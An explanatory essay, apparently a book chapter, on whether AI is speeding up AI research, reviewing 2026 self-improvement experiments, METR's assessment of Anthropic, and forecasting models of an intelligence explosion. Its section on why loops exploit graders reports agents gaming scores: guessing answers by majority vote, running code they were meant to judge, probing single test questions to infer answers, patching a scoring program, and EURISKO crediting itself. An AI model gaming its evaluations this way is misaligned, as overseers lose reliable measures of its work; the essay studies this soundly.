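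Gemini also writes AlphaEvolve's suggestions, so in this case an AI system improved the process that produces it. Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve does better with better models, so improving Gemini could in turn improve AlphaEvolve. But they did not test whether the faster kernel led to a better AlphaEvolve, and the effect of such a small saving would have been tiny.

### Eight days of rewriting an agent

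The company Weco AI built a system called AIDE² to improve an AI research agent. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two nested loops. In the inner loop, the research agent works on tasks such as training a model to reach a target. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first one's code and keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets better results. The underlying models stay the same, so all the gains come from the scaffold, the code around the models. Each version gets the same amount of money per task, so it can't get better results by spending more.

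AIDE² ran for eight days without human help. The outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the research agent's grade from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two other complete runs kept only two and four rewrites.

The successful rewrites resemble what human engineers do. The original agent always built on its best solution so far, and often got stuck refining one idea. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, and every five steps it tries to improve the best solution with a different strategy. It also gives the model a short summary of earlier attempts instead of the full history, which made typical prompts 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark.

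These gains carried over to four benchmarks that were not used to choose the rewrites. In a weather forecasting task unlike anything in the original set, the improved agents found the same kind of numerical improvement on all three attempts. The original agent and the human-built one each found something comparable at most once.

But the human-built agent did all the rewriting during those eight days, revising each accepted version to produce the next. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran a separate comparison, which they call the *ignition test*. The human-built agent and the version accepted at step 47 each served as the outer agent, and each had three runs of 50 steps to improve the step-47 version further.

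The runs led by the human-built agent reached an average grade of 0.782, and those led by the improved agent 0.780. The improved agent got close to its final score in about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-built one, which could mean faster improvement. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The step-47 agent was better at the forecasting task than the agent that had produced it, but three runs led by each agent were not enough to show that it was better at improving agents.

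### Models that edit their own weights

Developers normally change a model's weights by training. In two experiments published in November 2026, the model wrote the changes itself. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) calls this *self-rewriting*. The researchers gave an open model with 27 billion parameters its own graded answers to practice problems and let it read and change its weights with Python code. The model could test an edit by answering the same problems with and without it, but it could not use any training method.

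The model's best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The edit seems mostly to have fixed the model's habit of writing until it hit a limit of 16,384 tokens. On one problem, it repeated the same sentence 549 times. The edit changed one kind of setting by the same amount in many of the model's layers, and fewer answers then ran out of tokens. In another session, with a shorter limit, 96% of the answers the model finished were already correct, so the gain probably came from finishing more often rather than from better mathematics.

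Model size made a large difference. A model with 2 billion parameters made no edit at all. One with 4 billion broke itself by adding random noise to its weights, then withdrew its edits at the end. One with 9 billion submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Only the largest model measured the differences between its finished and unfinished answers and used them to choose an edit. This fits Yudkowsky's guess that a self-improvement loop needs some minimum ability to start, though the evidence comes from one family of models and only a few sessions.

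Fan and colleagues also report that the accuracy of the model in use rose over eight sessions and never fell. In five sessions the model withdrew its edit, and in three it submitted one that replaced the previous version. However, every session started from the original weights. The three edits were therefore separate attempts by the same model, and the sessions did not test whether an improved model would make better edits.

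*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) describes SelfWrite, a system in which the edited model writes the next edit. In each of five generations, the current model produced eight candidate edits. The system tested them on 500 problems that the model never saw and kept the best one if it helped. The edited model then wrote the candidates for the next generation. Accuracy on those problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%.

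| Generation | Gain in percentage points | Extra correct answers out of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 24 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 14 |
| 5 | None | 0 |

The gains did not grow, but that doesn't rule out a recursive gain, because the later edits may have been harder to find. Zhang and Li did not run the later generations with the unedited model as well, which they would have needed to do to settle the question. Each generation could also read the programs that earlier generations had written and see how well they had worked. A later model might therefore have succeeded because it had better examples to learn from, and the original model might have done equally well with the same examples.

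### Nine automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents searched for a better training method. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, chose the problem of training a strong model with labels from a weaker one. It stands in for the problem people would face in supervising machines smarter than themselves. They scored each method by the *performance gap recovered*:

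PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct labels − teacher's accuracy).

If the weak teacher scores 60% and the strong model would score 80% after training on correct labels, a student that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, sharing their code and findings, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000, less than many researchers earn in two months. The comparison was not quite equal, because the agents were free to invent new methods and worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working eight hours a day for a week would work 112.

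The methods did not always work in other settings. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best one scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming. The second best scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened results on programming. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's full training system, they found no clear improvement, though they suspect they applied it badly. In a follow-up in August, Anthropic had agents look for ways to train faults such as deception out of models. The best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

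The agents improved the training of two small models from another developer, but their own weights stayed the same, so the gains did not feed back to them. Anthropic suggests that future gains might, because better methods of this kind could help people train agents to judge research that has no simple score, which would make the agents more useful as researchers.

People still had a large part in the work. They gave each agent a different rough direction to start from, such as using the model's internal activity or reweighting the data. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress. People also designed the score. Wen and colleagues put a lot of effort into making their datasets hard to game, although the agents gamed them anyway. The newsletter Import AI (2026) overlooks this work when it calls proposing directions "the only meaningful role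 a human played in this research".

### Why a loop exploits its grader

Any score partly measures what people want and partly reflects error. A search that keeps the highest-scoring changes will favour those that are really better, but also those that benefit from the errors, and this problem gets worse as the search tries more candidates.

Luck is the simplest kind of error. Suppose 100 changes are all worthless, and chance moves their scores up or down with a standard deviation of one point. The best of them will appear, on average, about 2.5 points better than no change. SelfWrite's results may include some luck, because it picked the best of eight edits in each generation. The final model gained 2.50 points on the 500 problems used to choose the edits and 1.45 points on 500 others.

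Other errors are shortcuts that an agent can find. Wen and colleagues list several that they had not expected:

- On mathematics, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and chose that answer.
- On programming, where the task was to predict whether a piece of code was right, agents simply ran the code.
- Agents changed their prediction for a single test question and checked whether the overall score went up or down. This told them the correct answer.

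Limiting how often the agents could ask for a score stopped this only when the limit was around ten requests over hundreds of hours.

An even easier option for a system that grades itself is to change the grading. Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program that could revise its own rules of thumb and rated each one by the discoveries it led to. One rule earned a high rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule found something valuable.

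These errors can build up in a feedback loop because a false improvement becomes the starting point for the next round. A system that gets better at solving problems will probably also get better at finding loopholes. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine*, a theoretical design, would avoid the problem by rewriting itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* calls that requirement impractical and replaces the proof with tests, which brings back the need for a reliable grader.

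The usual defence is to show the agent one score while it works and use a different, hidden score to decide whether to keep a change. In AIDE², the research agent worked towards public scores, while the outer loop selected rewrites by results on private data. This seems to have helped. Srikanth and colleagues had the agents write small programs for graphics processors, then checked whether the speed gains carried over to real training runs. The original agent gamed the speed test in 55% of 38 cases, the final version in 32%, and the human-built agent in 39%.

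But hidden tests become less reliable with repeated use, because each decision to keep or reject a change reveals a little about them. After 99 decisions, a system may have adapted to them without ever seeing a question, so the results on the four outside benchmarks matter more than the rise from 0.703 to 0.778. A hidden test can also share the weaknesses of the visible one. Some of the shortcuts that Wen and colleagues found still worked on their harder test data, so the team recommends checking discoveries on entirely new datasets.

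Keeping the grader completely out of the agent's reach is also hard. One of the scoring programs in AIDE² had a bug that made it fail on every test case if one failed. The final agent's code included a patch that prevented this. The patch was a sensible repair, but an agent could also use this kind of access to corrupt its scoring.

### Research without a score

An agent cannot use a hidden test to find out which hypothesis deserves a month of work. To study how agents handle such questions, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues ran what they called *shadow evaluations* in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personalities that language models can adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble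 the data it learned from. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra money for computing on each question. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results.

The reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including reviewing the literature, running hundreds of experiments and repairing crashing machines. Their initial hypotheses were also much like those of the human researchers. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up too soon and settled for weaker ones. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other tried a few signals inside a model and, when those failed, concluded that no such signal would work, which the reviewer called "a huge leap".

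More resources would probably not have helped, since both agents finished with over half of their model budget unspent. They had another AI agent review their drafts, and it never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision. It raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that AI reviewers might be good enough to train better AI researchers. However, both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate.

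The agents did not significantly game these evaluations. They dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them, so their problem here was poor judgment, not the kind of cheating that Wen and colleagues saw.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written them, and they had already answered the questions themselves in their own way, so they might have been harsher than other reviewers. Still, neither rejection was close, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the experiment with newer models, which may do better.

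Sakana AI's *AI Scientist*, the subject of a 2026 paper in *Nature*, appears to have done better. It chooses ideas, runs experiments and writes up the results. In 2025, researchers submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR, another leading AI conference. The reviewers did not know which papers an AI had written, and one of the three scored above the threshold for acceptance. The researchers then withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand.

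These results are compatible. A workshop usually accepts less substantial work than the main conference, and peer review is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. One success in three attempts shows that an AI system can produce a paper that passes for competent research. The shadow evaluations set a higher standard, because people who had spent months on each question judged whether the agents had made progress on it.

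It is less clear how much this weakness would slow an intelligence explosion. Kirgis and colleagues say they do not know how much progress at the leading companies depends on open-ended research and how much comes from steadily improving well-defined scores. Anthropic suggests that agents could make up for poor judgment by trying very many ideas. That seems plausible when each idea takes a few hours to test on a small model and a computer can score the result. It would be much more expensive if each test were a large training run.

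### The untested link

The experiments provide good evidence for most of the loop. AI systems can find improvements to scaffolds, weights and training methods, and these improvements can be used in working systems. But nobody has clearly shown that the improved system is then better at finding the next improvement.

| Experiment | What changed | What made the changes | Was the improved system a better improver? |
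|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Code used to train Gemini | Gemini models | Not tested |
| AIDE² | An agent's scaffold | A human-built agent | No clear difference in a separate test |
| Self-rewriting | A model's weights | The original model each time | Not tested |
| SelfWrite | A model's weights | The latest edited model | Not tested against the original |
| Weak-to-strong researcher | A training method for other models | Claude Opus 4.6 | Not tested |

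This gap in the evidence doesn't count against recursive gains. The one direct test was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Srikanth and colleagues say a decisive version would be prohibitively expensive for them, but a leading AI company could afford one.

AIDE² also excluded the most likely source of recursive gain, because the models inside it never changed. New models are usually better than old ones at improving AI, as AlphaEvolve suggests. But people did much of the work of building the new models and also gave them more computing power. Measuring the feedback would require knowing how much of each new model's advantage came from the previous model's work.

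## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The leading AI companies use each new model to help build the next one. They can't repeat that work without AI to see how much longer it would have taken, so nobody has measured the feedback directly. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began to publish figures on how much their researchers rely on AI, and Anthropic let METR study its internal records for eleven weeks.

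### What the companies count

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic approved for use. Before February 2025, when the company released its programming tool Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

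AI can write a large share of engineers' code while making them only a little more productive. Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that isn't worth much.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced a broader measure, the share of AI R&D that Claude leads with only high-level supervision from people. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August, a figure that Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. If that 26% of the work took people no time and the rest went at its old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The gain could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if Claude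 leads many projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with.

OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, whatever the agent achieves in it. The ratio was below one before June, so it more than tripled in about two and a half months. OpenAI doesn't expect the pace of progress to rise as quickly as this ratio.

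*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. That ratio covers the whole company, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers use more agents than OpenAI's do. Wilmers and colleagues also found that even non-technical employees would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, which limits the effect of extra agent hours.

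People still steer much of the work. Over half of the successful tasks at OpenAI that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote. Newer figures, which OpenAI published in November, show that the agents' success varies widely by task. Without help, they completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for the software that runs trained models.

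Some of Anthropic's evidence is closer to research itself. The company tests each new model by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. However, this task has a fixed goal and an automatic score.

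Anthropic also tried to test Claude's judgment. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, preferred the model's step to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic chose moments when people had gone wrong, the result shows improvement between models, but not that Claude has better judgment than the researchers.

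A rough calculation shows how a large gain in coding can lead to a much smaller gain in overall AI progress. Suppose coding and all other work are equally important to a researcher, so that output is the square root of their product. If AI helps only with coding, eight times as much code makes the researcher √8, or about 2.8, times as productive. Research also needs compute for experiments. If compute is as important as labour and grows no faster than before, software progress becomes √2.8, or about 1.7, times as fast. Suppose also that half of all progress normally comes from growth in training compute, and that this growth hasn't changed. Overall progress is then only about 1.3 times as fast as before.

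### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To estimate the pace itself, METR sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR did not ask to use those models.

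Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, the kind that benchmarks measure best. The evidence that METR could publish comes mainly from the AECI, Anthropic's index of many benchmarks.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, compared with before |
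|---|---|
| Main analysis of the AECI | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Same index, other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| Overall judgment of most of the team | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them |

At 1.9 times its old pace, Anthropic made as much progress in one year as it used to make in almost two. But the 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty fit the data about equally well. The range from 1.1 to 2.9 therefore better reflects the uncertainty in the index, and its lower end would mean hardly any acceleration.

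METR gives two possible reasons for the lower estimate of 1.4. The scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It thinks factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but that AI now accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If this means 80% of the extra speed, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level. METR calls the 80% figure substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration to credit to AI. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the largest factor.

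So far AI mostly helps people do the research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers reported "signs of life". Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, and METR reports that the company removed a majority of the evidence the team found most informative. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to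 check, but said the details could show other companies how to speed up.

METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models, and it had sole control of its conclusions. But it disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict reviewed this member's work. It also noted that criticising redactions could lead companies to deny it access in future. Its conclusion deserves considerable weight because its team saw the evidence, but less than a result that others could reproduce.

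### The August risk report

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but had less than doubled its pace. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident of this because models were getting near-perfect scores on its most concrete tests.

METR also read the private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number.

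The exact factor attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company meets it if overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI R&D, and automated research could plausibly be the cause. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By November, Anthropic was telling prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

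It is harder to say whether METR's own estimate meets that threshold. The policy compares the current pace with the *fastest* sustained rate of the past, whereas METR used March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline. Part of that period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, so a pace twice as fast might still be less than twice the company's fastest sustained rate.

### From a doubled pace to researchers ten times faster

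In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, perhaps tenfold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and had not seen the redacted evidence. She works backwards from better models to the researchers who made them, in three steps.

First, if training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software progress has to account for all of the extra speed. Let f be the share of progress that normally comes from software, and x the factor by which software progress has to speed up. For the total pace to double,

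f · x + (1 − f) = 2, so x = 1 + 1/f.

Software has to advance 3 times as fast if it normally supplies half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it supplies two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it comes from AI.

Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute are about equally important. If the supply of experiment compute hasn't grown faster than before, the speed-up in labour must then be the square of the speed-up in software, or a factor of 4 to 9.

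Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the researchers need more and more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months they need a speed-up of about tenfold, but calls this very uncertain.

The growth equation shows how sensitive this last step is. Suppose λ and β are both 1, software normally improves threefold a year, and software progress has been twice as fast for six months. Software is then about 1.7 times better than it would otherwise have been, so further progress at the same rate takes 1.7 times as much research effort. Labour has to rise by the square of 1.7, or about 3, so the initial fourfold speed-up becomes twelvefold. If software progress has been three times as fast, the same calculation turns a ninefold speed-up into an 81-fold one. An 81-fold speed-up in researchers' work is hard to believe, so at least one of the assumptions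 is probably wrong for the upper part of Cotra's range.

Cotra points out that a tenfold speed-up in this sense is worth more than a tenfold increase in staff. It is as if every researcher did everything ten times as fast, and ten people who have to coordinate usually get less done than one person working at that speed.

The assumption about experiment compute matters most. If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates suggests, even unlimited labour might do no more than double research effort. In that case, software progress could not speed up two- to threefold without more compute. So if METR's figures are right, either labour can replace compute fairly well or Anthropic's researchers had a lot more compute for experiments.

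Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they did have more. A company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

If compute stays on its old trend, labour has to become about 7.4 times as productive to triple software progress. If compute rises in the same proportion as labour, both need only triple. Tadepalli calculates that counting this increase in compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half.

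METR's finding that training compute grew no faster than before doesn't answer this objection, because companies run experiments on the same machines separately from training. OpenAI reports a similar mixture of causes. In August 2026 its researchers ran more experiments per person than at any time since its records began in January 2025, but it notes that its available compute had also grown significantly.

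If AI made it worth buying more compute for experiments, it indirectly caused the progress that came from those experiments. But an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would have to happen on a fixed stock of hardware, so it wouldn't benefit from extra compute.

### How reliable are researchers' own estimates?

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to Anthropic staff's own estimates. In informal emoji polls on Slack in October, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

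In an earlier, more careful poll in March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output with what they would have produced without AI on the same kinds of projects. The median answer was that they produced about four times as much with AI. The company found this plausible but expected the true figure to be somewhat lower.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines the strongest version of the claim as meaning that Anthropic would be equally happy to give up all AI if its technical staff could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking as well as programming. Redwood Research considered a speed-up of that size very unlikely.

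There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that its staff survey provided little evidence about risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

METR had seen the problem in its own randomised trial in early 2025. Experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster. The same error would make a true speed-up look about one and a half times as large as it is. If Anthropic's staff make that error, their estimate of 12 would fall to 8, which is still very large. For the true figure to be 2, they would have to be overestimating by a factor of six.

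That trial used much weaker models, and METR has struggled to repeat it. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that many developers now refuse to take part because they don't want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most stay away, the experiment will underestimate the benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several agents at once.

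Some of the work that AI speeds up most is work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one kind of software error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years, because nobody would have spent that long on them. A researcher who counts all the time a person would have needed for such work will report a much larger gain than the company receives.

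### Other explanations for the rise

The index began to rise faster in late 2025, when METR thinks causes other than AI were important. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests one such cause in the case of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's leading model of spring 2026. The paper cites leaked information that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of computing power on this one model, progress would jump once and then return to its old rate.

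The best evidence against a one-time jump comes from unreleased models. If progress had jumped only once, later models should improve at the old rate. METR's scores for newer, unreleased models made a lasting change in the trend look more likely. METR also knew when most employees had gained access to each model, so it could place the unreleased models on the same timeline as the others. Outsiders who study only released models may notice a change months late. The scores show that the faster pace continued, but they don't show what caused it.

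An earlier acceleration shows that AI need not be the cause. The 90% speed-up that Epoch AI dates to April 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more emphasis on reinforcement learning. At that time, Anthropic's best model could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes, so it can't have done much AI research. People had found a better way to train models, and a similar advance in 2025 might have had the same effect. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so it already includes most of the gains from the earlier change.

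The rise could also come partly from Anthropic concentrating on the abilities that its internal benchmarks measure, which would raise its scores without an equal improvement elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a test from November 2026 in which six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, tried real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, even though two of the models had the highest scores on its capabilities index. This result is compatible with METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks, but it means that research as a whole may have sped up by less than the scores suggest.

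### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Ramez Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but argues from public data that this feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Improvements get harder to find, so companies need exponentially more resources to maintain the same pace of progress. Much of the help from better AI may therefore go toward preventing a slowdown. Naam also saw no sign of runaway acceleration in the public record, though he wrote in September, before METR published its assessment. He concedes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be underestimating it too.

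Cotra also argues from the growing difficulty of improvements, but concludes that if the pace has still doubled, AI must be helping a great deal. Naam argues that the amount of help needed will keep rising. Both can be right, since a doubled pace doesn't mean that the loop can sustain itself.

The growth equation makes this more precise. Let s be the strength of the loop, with 1 as the level at which it sustains itself, and suppose that outside inputs such as staff and hardware grow at a steady rate. If s is below 1, software progress eventually settles at

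1 / (1 − s)

times the pace it would have without any feedback. Naam's estimate corresponds to an s between 0.1 and 0.2, which would make progress only 11% to 25% faster. A loop with an s of 0.5 would double the pace of software progress, and one with an s of two-thirds would triple it. Both would still depend on outside inputs, and progress would fade if the supply of people and chips stopped growing.

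Cotra's range of two to three for software progress therefore fits a loop much stronger than Naam thinks but still too weak to sustain itself. That range is close to what Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply, since a gain of 9% per index point against a threshold of 15% gives an s of 0.6. However, the formula describes a settled pace, and research inside these companies has been changing for only about a year. A sudden improvement in AI tools could produce a temporary burst of progress even if the loop were as weak as Naam believes. A loop that had just passed the threshold might also do no more than double the pace in its first year.

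To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know how fast software improves when compute and staff grow no faster than before. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, but it withdrew from METR's planned check of the split between improving its models and making them safer. METR had not reached a conclusion when the check ended. Testing Tadepalli's objection requires a different figure, the growth in compute for experiments. If that growth stayed on its old trend while software improved two or three times as fast, much more of the acceleration would have to come from AI labour.

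## What a feedback loop does to forecasts

Forecasters usually extend a past trend, which works as long as the causes of the trend stay the same. At first, the length of task that AI can complete doubled about every seven months, as Chan and colleagues note. During those years, companies bought chips and hired researchers at fairly steady rates. In the growth equation, inputs that grow steadily produce steady exponential progress, so the slope of the trend depended partly on buying and hiring. As AI takes over more of the research, the slope depends more on how fast AI improves, and the old data contain little information about that.

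Future progress could be slower or faster than the past trend suggests. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) expect training compute and staff to grow more slowly in future, which would slow progress without help from AI. A strong feedback loop could more than offset that slowdown.

Forecasting also gets harder as the loop gets stronger, because a loop of strength s below 1 eventually multiplies the pace of software progress by 1/(1 − s). If s is 0.2 and a forecaster uses 0.1, the forecast pace is about a tenth too low. If s is 0.9 and the forecaster uses 0.8, the forecast pace is half the true pace.

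### Two curves that look alike at first

Suppose some measure of ability starts at 1 and doubles every three months. On a faster curve, the first doubling also takes three months, but each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The first n doublings on this curve take a total of 30 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months. The last column of the table follows the faster curve until the doubling time would fall below 1.5 months, then holds it at 1.5 months.

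| Months | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% shorter | The same, with a minimum of 1.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 9 | 8 | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| 12 | 16 | 29 | 29 |
| 18 | 64 | 415 | 379 |
| 24 | 256 | About 40,000 | About 6,100 |
| 30 | 1,024 | Infinite | About 97,000 |

After six months, the two main curves differ by only 9%. A test as imprecise as METR's was for Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't distinguish them even after a year, when the faster curve is 1.8 times as high. Someone who fitted a steady exponential to the first six months of the faster curve would forecast about 350-fold growth after two years, which is less than a hundredth of the true figure.

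If each doubling is one turn of the loop, the minimum in the last column is the shortest possible generation time. This limit has little effect in the first 18 months. After that, it keeps growth from becoming infinite and leaves steady exponential growth at twice the original speed. Growth could still accelerate if later turns achieved more than a doubling, so a forecaster needs to know both how long a turn takes and how much growth it produces.

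Dates are easier to forecast than levels of ability. Growing about 1,000-fold takes ten doublings, or 30 months at a steady three months each. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the last, it takes 24 months, and if each takes 20% less, a little over 13. After two years, growth is 256-fold at the steady pace and about 1,000-fold with the 5% reduction, while with the 20% reduction the curve has already gone to infinity. A forecaster who is unsure how quickly the doublings shrink can therefore give a useful range of dates for a particular milestone, but hardly any useful estimate of how capable AI will be on a particular date.

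### Vinge's limit on prediction

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a 1993 essay for a NASA symposium, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge argued that people's models of the future would stop working once minds greater than human existed. He wrote that science fiction writers had been among the first to notice the problem, because they felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to write about what came next.

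In the same essay, Vinge expected people to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years, and said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030. This forecast is consistent with his argument, because the arrival of the first such system comes before the wall.

Some things beyond that point are also predictable. Anyone who had seen AlphaZero's results could predict that it would beat a grandmaster, but they couldn't predict its moves, because someone who could predict every move could play just as well. In the same way, people might correctly forecast that a superhuman system will make chips more efficient without knowing how.

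Physical and mathematical limits, such as the speed of light, should hold for any mind. But they only rule things out, and most are too far from current technology to narrow a forecast for the next few years.

The loop's speed is harder to predict than Vinge's date or the physical limits. If training a leading model takes three months, the loop can turn only four times a year, unless an AI system finds a way to improve models without a full training run. Every forecast of speed contains an assumption about what AI will not discover, and that assumption becomes less safe as AI gets better at discovery.

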